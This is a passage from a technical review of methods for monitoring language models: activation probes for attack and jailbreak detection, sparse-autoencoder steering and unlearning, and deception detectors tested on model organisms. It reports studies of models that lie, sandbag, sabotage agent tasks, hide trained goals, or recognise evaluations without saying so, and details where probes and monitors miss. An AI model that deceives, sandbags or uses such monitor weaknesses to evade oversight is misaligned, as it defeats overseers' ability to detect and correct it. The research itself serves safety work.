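| Attention probe | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
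| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The plain linear probe misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt because it averages over all tokens. An attack that takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens contributes only about a thousandth of the average. Using the highest running average finds the attack, but a long harmless prompt has many running averages, and any of them could trigger a false positive. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest. It worked well on long prompts after training only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

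The selected probe performs nearly as well as the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe to classify the clear cases and sending the rest, fewer than 10% of prompts, to the language model gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has put probes informed by this work into Gemini. Disguised attacks remain a problem for every classifier in the table.

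These figures are compatible with the AUROC of 0.999 on harmful intent, since the task, the prompts and the strict threshold all differ. But they show that a nearly perfect AUROC on one out-of-distribution set is weak evidence of similar performance on another.

Anthropic had to solve a related problem. An exchange that ends in harmful instructions often begins innocently, but its label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training teaches a probe to suspect innocent openings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens at a time and weight the training loss at each position $t$ by

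$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights concentrate. In a harmful exchange, the probe then learns mostly from the passages it already finds most suspicious. In a harmless one, the same weights heavily penalise any confident alarm.

A linear probe using activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. A separate language model trained to detect such attacks did only slightly better. The two made rather different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

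The full system uses a probe to check every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a language model. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed along about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a single language-model classifier that reads every exchange. In roughly 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues and the Gemini team both rely on labelled examples and use no SAE. Neither group reports testing one, so their results show that probes are useful but leave open whether SAEs would have helped.

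Researchers are extending probes to AI agents, which act over many steps. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes detected sabotage better than every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, and at a fraction of the cost, although false alarms may be a problem in practice. Probes have also been found to generalise better if the monitor appends an instruction describing the classification task. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) investigates which part of that instruction helps. Adding the instruction combines prompting with probing, since the model does some of the classifying before the probe reads its activations.

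*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns against treating a high AUROC as proof that an alarm works. It cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 that did not necessarily identify malicious content, and a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make agents less successful.

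## Steering, unlearning and removing a spurious cue

Probes only read a model's activations. Many researchers hoped that SAE latents would also let them change what a model does, by steering its answers towards a concept, removing dangerous knowledge or stopping a classifier from relying on the wrong cue. Simpler methods exist for all three tasks, such as prompting, fine-tuning or editing the training data. The main experiments compare SAEs with such methods on real models. They test usefulness but don't measure recovery, which is how closely a latent matches a true feature.

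### How AxBench scores steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning, SAEs and several kinds of steering vector on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four layers, two per model, the researchers took 500 concept descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with machine-written labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers per concept that included the concept, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model served as negative examples. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense, such as "bank" meaning a lender when the concept is river banks.

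In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ten everyday instructions. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($s_c$), for relevance to the instruction ($s_i$) and for fluency ($s_f$), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to score it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. The table gives averages over the four layers.

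| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a few added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
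| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

A steered answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least five in six SAE-steered answers failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. In detection, the SAE latents did far worse than a classifier that only counts words.

Methods that detected concepts well did not reliably steer well. Wu and colleagues tested nine methods on both tasks. The rank correlation between the methods' average detection and steering scores works out to 0.33, below the roughly 0.7 needed for significance with a sample that small. The linear probe was second-best at detection and almost the worst at steering.

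For example, suppose a concept adds $(1,0)$ to an activation, and an unrelated property adds a random multiple of $(1,1)$. The best probe is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second number from the first cancels the unrelated property. But steering along $(1,-1)$ also changes the second number, which the concept never affects. The difference in means is $(1,0)$, which is a noisier detector but the right direction for steering. A probe can therefore detect a concept perfectly without matching the concept's direction.

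### What SAE-derived concepts do to the comparison

Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps the SAEs in one way, because every concept then has a latent labeled with it, even if the label is inaccurate. Someone who wants to steer a model away from flattery can't be sure that an SAE has a latent for it.

It also hurts them, because the labels may be wrong. Suppose a latent that fires on the word "pitch" is labelled "baseball". The other methods learn from examples about baseball, and the judge checks the answers for baseball, but the SAE has to steer with its "pitch" latent. Its score therefore depends on the label as well as the latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels favour individual words over abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor results.

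For their second SAE entry, they ignored the labels and chose the latent that best separated the training examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Bad labels therefore explain most of the gap in detection. Bad labels could also explain the gap in steering, but only if the latents that best detect a concept differ from those that best steer towards it.

The concepts also make the ranking a weaker guide to other uses of steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that they are often very specific and are not organised by subject or level of detail. Adding a harmless topic to an answer is also quite different from what safety researchers want to do, such as making a model admit to something in an audit. Prompting has an advantage on AxBench because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions.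 That advantage may be smaller with a model that has learned to hide its behaviour.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the latents best suited to detecting a concept usually differ from those best suited to steering. One latent they tested fires on the word "primary". When they boosted it strongly, the model repeated "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promotes the word "hair", and boosting it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

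To tell the two kinds apart, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours according to the logit lens. They then boost the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether those tokens become likely. With $r$ and $p$ the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{boosted}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p.$$

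The "hair" latent scores 0.81 and the "primary" latent almost zero. The score needs no labelled examples. The table shows the results on Gemma-2-9B when Arad and colleagues kept only latents that scored at least 0.1. The rows for other methods repeat the original AxBench results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
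| SAE, rerun with selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before they selected anything. At layer 31, rerunning the test accounts for three quarters of the gain. In their own runs, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher starting score. The judge is probably not the main reason, since *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for its own run of the prompting baseline on the 9B model, almost exactly the original figure. The two groups may have applied the steering differently.

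The improved averages also cover only concepts whose latents passed the output-score threshold, while the figures for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. In a random sample of latents from every layer, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. A fair comparison would score prompting on the same subset of concepts, where it might do better too. The output score is still useful for predicting which latents will steer, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no latent that passes.

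Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels instead. They matched latents with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches per forum. With these labels, the latents for several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though not as well as prompting. But the LoRA score they compare against was measured on AxBench's own concepts, and prompting also improved with the new labels, so a tag like "baseball" may be an easier target than a typical Neuronpedia description.

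They have a good answer to part of this objection. If the new concepts were merely easier, the gap between the latents and prompting should have stayed, but it mostly closed on the rating for the concept alone. So the remaining gap in the overall score comes from less relevant or less fluent answers, which fits their description of latent steering as controlled damage to the model. They also found that dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, and that very sparse SAEs steered no better than less sparse ones. Wang and colleagues had found that the link between interpretability and steering was strongest in very sparse SAEs.

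Both replies show that AxBench underestimated SAEs, and both needed a better way of choosing latents to show it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that ranking latents by their statistical association with the behaviour is a suboptimal way to choose them for steering. The paper suggests adding related latents, because an SAE often splits one concept across several.

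### Steering methods that match prompting

Some newer methods reach the level of prompting without using an SAE. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the fact that a prompt also changes activations. They ran a model on the same answer with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method lets the activation at each token determine the strength:

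$$h_i \to h_i + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i + b)\,v,$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. They train $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations resemble the prompted ones.

This scored 0.871 on the 2B model and 1.120 on the 9B model when applied at every layer, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting, but the 2B model's answers became noticeably less relevant. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce the intervention from a written description, had already reached 0.742 and 1.091. Heyman and Vandeputte also used steering to induce three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, in three other models. It beat prompting at the same level of coherence, slightly in some cases and clearly in others. Steering did less well on formatting instructions. On Gemma-2-9B, their best version followed 72% of these instructions, compared with 86% for prompting, but using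 steering and prompting together raised this to 93%.

One of their simpler baselines, a single constant vector added at layer 20 of the 9B model and trained to imitate prompting, scored 0.903. The SAE latents in AxBench scored 0.191 at the same layer. Useful directions for these concepts therefore exist at that layer, and steering with only one direction doesn't explain the SAEs' low score. Unlike an SAE latent, though, the trained vector needs examples of every concept.

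Fine-tuning has improved as well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA on the 2B model's 500 concepts, where AxBench had reported about 0.64. Differences between the evaluations may explain some of the rise, but calling a method "as good as LoRA" claims less if the comparison uses the older score. The same paper also reports that, for another kind of adapter, the learning rate that gave the best steering gave worse detection, with an AUROC of 0.571 instead of 0.607.

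### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

Steering can also suppress what a model knows. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To rule out guessing, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options. For Gemma-2B, this left 172 of the 1,273 questions.

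The latents chosen for unlearning fired often on dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia text. One fired on text about natural selection and adaptation. With this latent set to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with over 99% confidence. Setting it to about −20 wherever it fired made the model just as confident in a wrong answer. The model had not lost the knowledge in any ordinary sense, since a model without it would have spread its probability across the answers.

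The baseline was RMU, which fine-tunes a model so that its activations change on dangerous text and stay the same on ordinary text. On Gemma-2-2B, the SAE method could suppress about as many answers as RMU. It reduced accuracy more on unrelated questions in history, geography and computer science, but did less damage to the model's prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way people intervene with them would have to improve a lot. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) later reported a modified SAE method that preserved harmless knowledge better than both RMU and the earlier version.

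Farrell and colleagues also ran a control relevant to recovery. They used the chosen latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed the activation along the directions of random latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this worked much worse than using the chosen latents' own directions, so the directions mattered. On the older Gemma-2B, it worked just as well. The latents in that model were useful only for detecting biology, and almost any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

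Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, rely entirely on detection. They train a linear classifier on SAE latents to recognise when an answer reaches a forbidden topic, and the system then replies "I don't know". On hazardous cybersecurity questions, this lowered accuracy more than RMU and three other methods that change the weights, while general knowledge stayed within 1% of the original.

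The comparison leaves out the most obvious baseline, a linear probe on the raw activations that triggers the same reply. Li and colleagues prove that the detector's miss rate limits how much knowledge leaks out, and its false-alarm rate limits the damage to other answers. This proof applies to any detector, and probes trained on labelled data have usually matched or beaten classifiers built on latents. SAE latents did help with debugging, by pointing to the style of the training answers, rather than their subject, as a possible source of some false alarms. The knowledge remains in the weights, so the method protects a model behind a company's interface but not one that people can download.

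Wu and colleagues mention one earlier study that successfully used SAEs for suppression, stopping models from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in code.

### Removing gender from a classifier of biographies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), the best-known attempt to remove a cue without labels for it. SCR, the SAEBench score, is automated and derived from that paper's test. The original test planted the same fault by training a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, then evaluated it on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

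The classifier took the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, as input. Marks and co-workers found the 67 latents that most affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data. They read the passages on which each latent fired, judged 55 of the latents to be irrelevant to profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided data with those latents still set to zero.

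| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An accuracy of 50% on gender means that the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender. SHIFT with retraining did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which Marks and co-workers assumed they did not have. They also tried using the balanced labels to choose which 55 latents to remove. This gave the same overall accuracy as human judgement but lower accuracy on the worst group, so reading the latents had been informative. Single neurons were too hard to interpret for anyone to choose which ones to remove.

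This is a complete success on a planted fault, but most of it has a simple explanation. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online forum post, shows that most of the effect came from ten latents in the SAE on the model's token embeddings, where each token still has a fixed vector and the model has not yet combined any words. Removing only those ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave a similar accuracy of 84%, but only 58.5% in the worst group.

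A classifier trained on the biographies after deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" reached 93.7% at layer 1, and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, the layer Marks and co-workers used, it reached only 86.5%. Choosing layer 1 because of its score on the balanced set would use labels that the task rules out, so the results suggest that deleting words works about as well as SHIFT, not better. Deleting words also takes much less work, since it needs no SAE and nobody has to read 67 latents.

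### What is left of the claim

Marks concludes from strong baselines of this kind that the experiment is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seemed, and that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than he had thought. He still holds the underlying argument. In his view, the impressive part was that people who knew the classifier used gender could remove that cue without any labelled data that separated gender from profession, not that they discovered the cue.

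Word deletion also needs no gender labels, only a person's knowledge of which words express gender. So the claim that hardly any other technique could work without such labels is wrong for cues that a list of words can capture.

It may still hold for cues that no list of words can capture. In Marks's example, a model's answers match its user's beliefs instead of its own. If a few latents represented the user's beliefs, someone could recognise those latents and switch them off.

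This argument makes sense, but the biographies don't test it. It only works if the SAE has latents for something abstract and probably rare, the labels are accurate enough to identify them, and the intervention removes the cue completely. A reply to the post raises the concern that SHIFT may have succeeded only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deletion fails. Removing the 45 later latents more than doubled the original accuracy in the worst group, but this is only weak evidence against that concern because later latents can also respond to the word "she".

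SHIFT has an advantage over deletion in that it can reveal a cue nobody had thought of, but Marks is unsure how useful interpretability is for that. The post proposes harder tests, such as improving a deception probe, or removing sycophancy from a reward model (the model that scores answers during training) while keeping its preference for correct answers. Word deletion would be a reasonable baseline for both, but would probably do badly.

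## Detecting deception and hidden evaluation awareness

Reading a model's internals ought to help most with detecting deception, because a model that deceives well gives the same answers as an honest one. But deception detectors are hard to test. Researchers need answers known to be lies and answers known to be honest, and capable models rarely lie spontaneously in ways anyone can confirm. Most datasets therefore plant the lie by instructing a model to lie, giving it a character to play, or fine-tuning it.

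### When a false statement is a lie

A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. A model that names the wrong capital city may be mistaken, in which case a lie detector should not flag it. *Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, accepts three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The conversation may already contain the truth, for instance in the output of a tool that the model then misreports. The model may give the true answer when nothing pushes it to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact it now denies.

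The kind of evidence affects how much a white-box tool could add. If the truth is in the conversation, anyone who reads the transcript can spot the lie. In the other two cases, the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another, so a reader can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model lied.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nearly all existing labels of deception are doubtful. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. An opossum playing dead causes a false belief by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. A harder case is a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded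 for favouring certain nationalities and penalised by a monitor for any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, but the summaries alone don't show whether it was planning to fool the monitor or had only picked up a habit of tone.

A different problem is that role-play can make it unclear whether a model is lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a large test of honesty, pressures models to contradict what they believe. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false answers, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been saying false things as an actor does on stage, without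 lying to its audience.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, but after the MASK scenarios, one sentence telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be an honest mistake, even though Gemini would say otherwise without the prompt.

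They do not find a way round these problems. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning are sound for current models, but they miss any deception the model does not write down. Fine-tuning a belief into a model leaves open whether the model adopted it. They conclude that nobody can yet test whether a detector works on strategic deception, which is a weaker claim than saying that detectors will fail. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a model has no hidden plan. It matters less for a monitor that only has to flag false reports or sabotage, since those do harm whatever the model intends.

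### Apollo Research's probes

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers at Apollo Research published the deception probes that later studies usually start from. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reuses the design and describes it in detail. Each training pair consists of two copies of a true statement, cut off five words before the end, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". One copy follows a system prompt describing an honest assistant, and the other follows a prompt describing a deceptive one. The probe is trained only on the statement's tokens.

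Those tokens are identical in both copies, so the probe has to use something the model carried over from the system prompt. Apollo hoped this would be an intention to finish the sentence falsely. But it might be little more than a trace of the word "deceptive", so it is important to test the probe on other kinds of lies.

Apollo trained its probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The tests included characters with a reason to lie, a simulated trader who hides insider trading, and a model that deliberately underperforms (sandbags) on a safety evaluation. The team compared logistic regression, difference in means and probes on SAE latents. Logistic regression was best at distinguishing deceptive answers from ordinary conversation.

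Apollo reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method averages the probe's score over each response, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of those averages, but the code used the 99th percentile of single-token scores. Setting the threshold from the averages reduced recall on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding when to raise an alarm.

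Cooney and colleagues also compared an Apollo-style probe with a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that read the transcript. They prompted 31 models to lie or be honest about trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. GPT-5.5 Pro saw each model's answer and any written reasoning, but not the system prompt. They scored both methods by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

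On Llama 3.3 70B, the model Apollo had used, the probe scored 0.84 and the reader 0.53. On Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model that reasons in writing, the probe again scored 0.84, but the reader scored 0.98. The probe also outscored the reader on the Gemma 3 models, which, like Llama 3.3, write no reasoning before they answer. The reader, GPT-5.5 Pro, presumably knew most of the trivia answers, but it could hardly tell a lie from a mistake without seeing the model's reasoning. The white-box tool thus added most where the model wrote no reasoning that could reveal its intention.

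### Results on more varied lies

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, mixes prompted lies with lies that come from fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes performed close to chance in many of its settings. So did a black-box method that classifies the pattern of a model's answers to a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions.

Bad labels may explain some of this. In one part of Liars' Bench, models face multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and a wrong answer under pressure counts as a lie if the model otherwise answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama samples. It disagreed with the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If a share $m$ of the "honest" labels and a share $q$ of the "lie" labels are wrong, a detector that is always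 right will score

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{m+q}{2}.$$

If every disputed label were wrong, the ceiling would be 0.765. It is probably higher, because a model that abandons its own answer under pressure may be lying even if the answer key is wrong.

*Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* briefly summarizes tests by Rowan Wang and co-workers, published by Anthropic in November 2025, on a collection of models that say things they believe to be false. The tests used five settings. Asking a model in a separate conversation whether its answer was a lie detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88, and general training for honesty raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. Cooney and colleagues cite a result for Apollo-style probes on only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the probes did poorly on it. Wang and co-workers counted a statement as a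 lie if the model held the opposite belief in any context, even if that belief was not active when it answered. This definition puts probes at a disadvantage compared with a separate question, because a probe cannot find a belief that is not active.

In a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that each of the five linear probes it tested gave significantly inverted scores on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Inverted scores are more worrying than random ones because they mislead anyone who relies on them.

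Fine-tuned lie detectors can generalise poorly, as probes do. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Training on examples where the model falsely denied being able to draw with text characters helped it detect deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt.

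The labels were also uncertain. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information, and nearly half did for one kind of sycophancy. Some models may have been unable to report the truth. When a star next to an answer led a model to choose it, the model's later explanation didn't mention the star, but the model may have been unable to detect the star's influence.

### SAE latents labelled as deception

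If an SAE had a latent for lying, an auditor could watch that latent instead of using labelled examples. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues tried this in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), using a social deduction game. A model playing the secret leader of one faction has to tell the other players which side it is on, and will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

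In a Gemma model, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one relevant latent, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The researchers then turned more than a hundred deception-related latents up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, but the model kept lying. The same procedure with a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method itself worked.

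The samples were small, at 2 to 30 games per model. The role-play problem also applies fully here, because players of such a game are supposed to bluff, so a latent for real deception might correctly stay inactive. Even so, an auditor who trusted the labels would have missed the lies.

DeLeeuw and colleagues report better results without labels. They gave Llama 149 insider-trading prompts and compared latents between the responses that made the trade and those that refused. The two groups separated clearly, but the latents that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Responses that make a trade naturally involve these topics more than refusals do, so the separation probably reflects the subject matter and is weak evidence about deception.

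### Models trained to hide something

Probes had an early success on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Anthropic built a probe from a model's activations on a generic question about whether it was doing something dangerous, paired once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The probe worked across several base models, triggers and training methods because whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was very prominent in the activations. The researchers left open whether natural deception would be as easy to detect. Smith and colleagues suspect that sleeper agents follow a conditioned reflex, which would make the result weak evidence about strategic lying.

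Cooney and colleagues tried to plant beliefs more convincingly. They surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. AuditBench, for instance, had checked only that the behaviour appears. Llama 3.3 70B, on which many organisms are built, also confessed to four hidden behaviours it had never learned, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to direct questions about them.

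The researchers' own 13 organisms, built on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, reason openly about a secret but deny it in their answers. One secret is the belief that the user is female. To check that this belief was more than a memorised phrase, the researchers gave the organisms that held it new tasks, such as translating a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms built on the weaker base model acted on the belief in 60% of cases, compared with 78% for those built on the stronger one.

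The table shows median scores for three detectors. The "did you lie?" probe was designed for the study. The model is asked that question after each answer, and the probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
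| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo-style probe had an AUROC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but its threshold, set on ordinary conversation, no longer separated the two. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, though the comparison favours the language model because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief.

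They also gave the untrained Qwen model the gender secret in a system prompt. The "did you lie?" probe then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training had probably hurt its performance. The Apollo-style probe was still at chance, so its failure on the gender organisms is better explained by this kind of lie than by fine-tuning.

*Telling FIBS* later did much better on seven of the same hidden behaviours plus one of its own. Its probes were trained on up to 153,000 transcripts of 28 kinds, nearly all with the truth visible in the conversation. The larger probes read many layers and tokens at once. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. In one test, two organisms denied the same hidden goal in the same words, though only one had it, and the probe could tell which one.

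More data seems to help here, whereas mixing more kinds of lie did not help Hopkins and colleagues. The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI varied the number of examples while always drawing on all 28 kinds of lie, so its scaling curve does not show what adding a new kind would do.

On these organisms, FAR.AI's most flexible type of probe, a small transformer, did not beat a simple black-box method overall. The black-box method is to ask the model whether its answer was truthful and compare the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying deception. This can work even when an organism prints a denial, because it may still give the admission more probability than an honest model would. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the transformer probe.

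FAR.AI's probes did help catch sabotage by agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. The gain in AUROC was small in one environment, where the best score was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that reads only actions. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on one large Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did.

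The failures are harder to interpret. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on an organism that underperforms in mathematics, though it rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Another organism promotes a fictional company to business customers and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught its denials to business customers almost perfectly but rarely flagged the same denials to free users. FAR.AI suggests that in these cases the model does not believe, at that moment, that it has the hidden goal, and supports this for the mathematics case with answers from activation oracles. That may well be right, but revising a label requires evidence independent of the probe, because a miss could never count against the probe if researchers revised the label whenever the two disagreed.

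### A planted signal of evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually measure this recognition by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested was lower for Opus 4.6, at 2.3% compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

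Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, planted a visible sign of this hidden recognition by training Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents describe the fictional X100 series of models, which add the section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. The trained model then used the marker but also discussed it at length in its reasoning, so they trained it further on examples that kept the marker in the final answer but from which another model had deleted all talk of evaluation.

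The training largely worked. When the system prompt identifies the model as an X100, it puts the marker on 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on 14.8% of answers to real user messages from the WildChat collection. The model's open remarks about being tested became rare except on the capability tests, where the rate stayed at or below 20%.

The marker gives every prompt a label, which the researchers used to test three families of tools: ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles. All of them were built from the original model, so none could have learned what the marker means. Each tool read the activations before the marker's position and predicted whether the marker would appear. The table gives the AUROC of each family's best version at the best position, which is just before the model starts to reason. BBH is a set of reasoning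 problems, and the last two benchmarks include prompts that deliberately hint at a test.

| Benchmark | Answers with the marker | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 14.8% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 63.2% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
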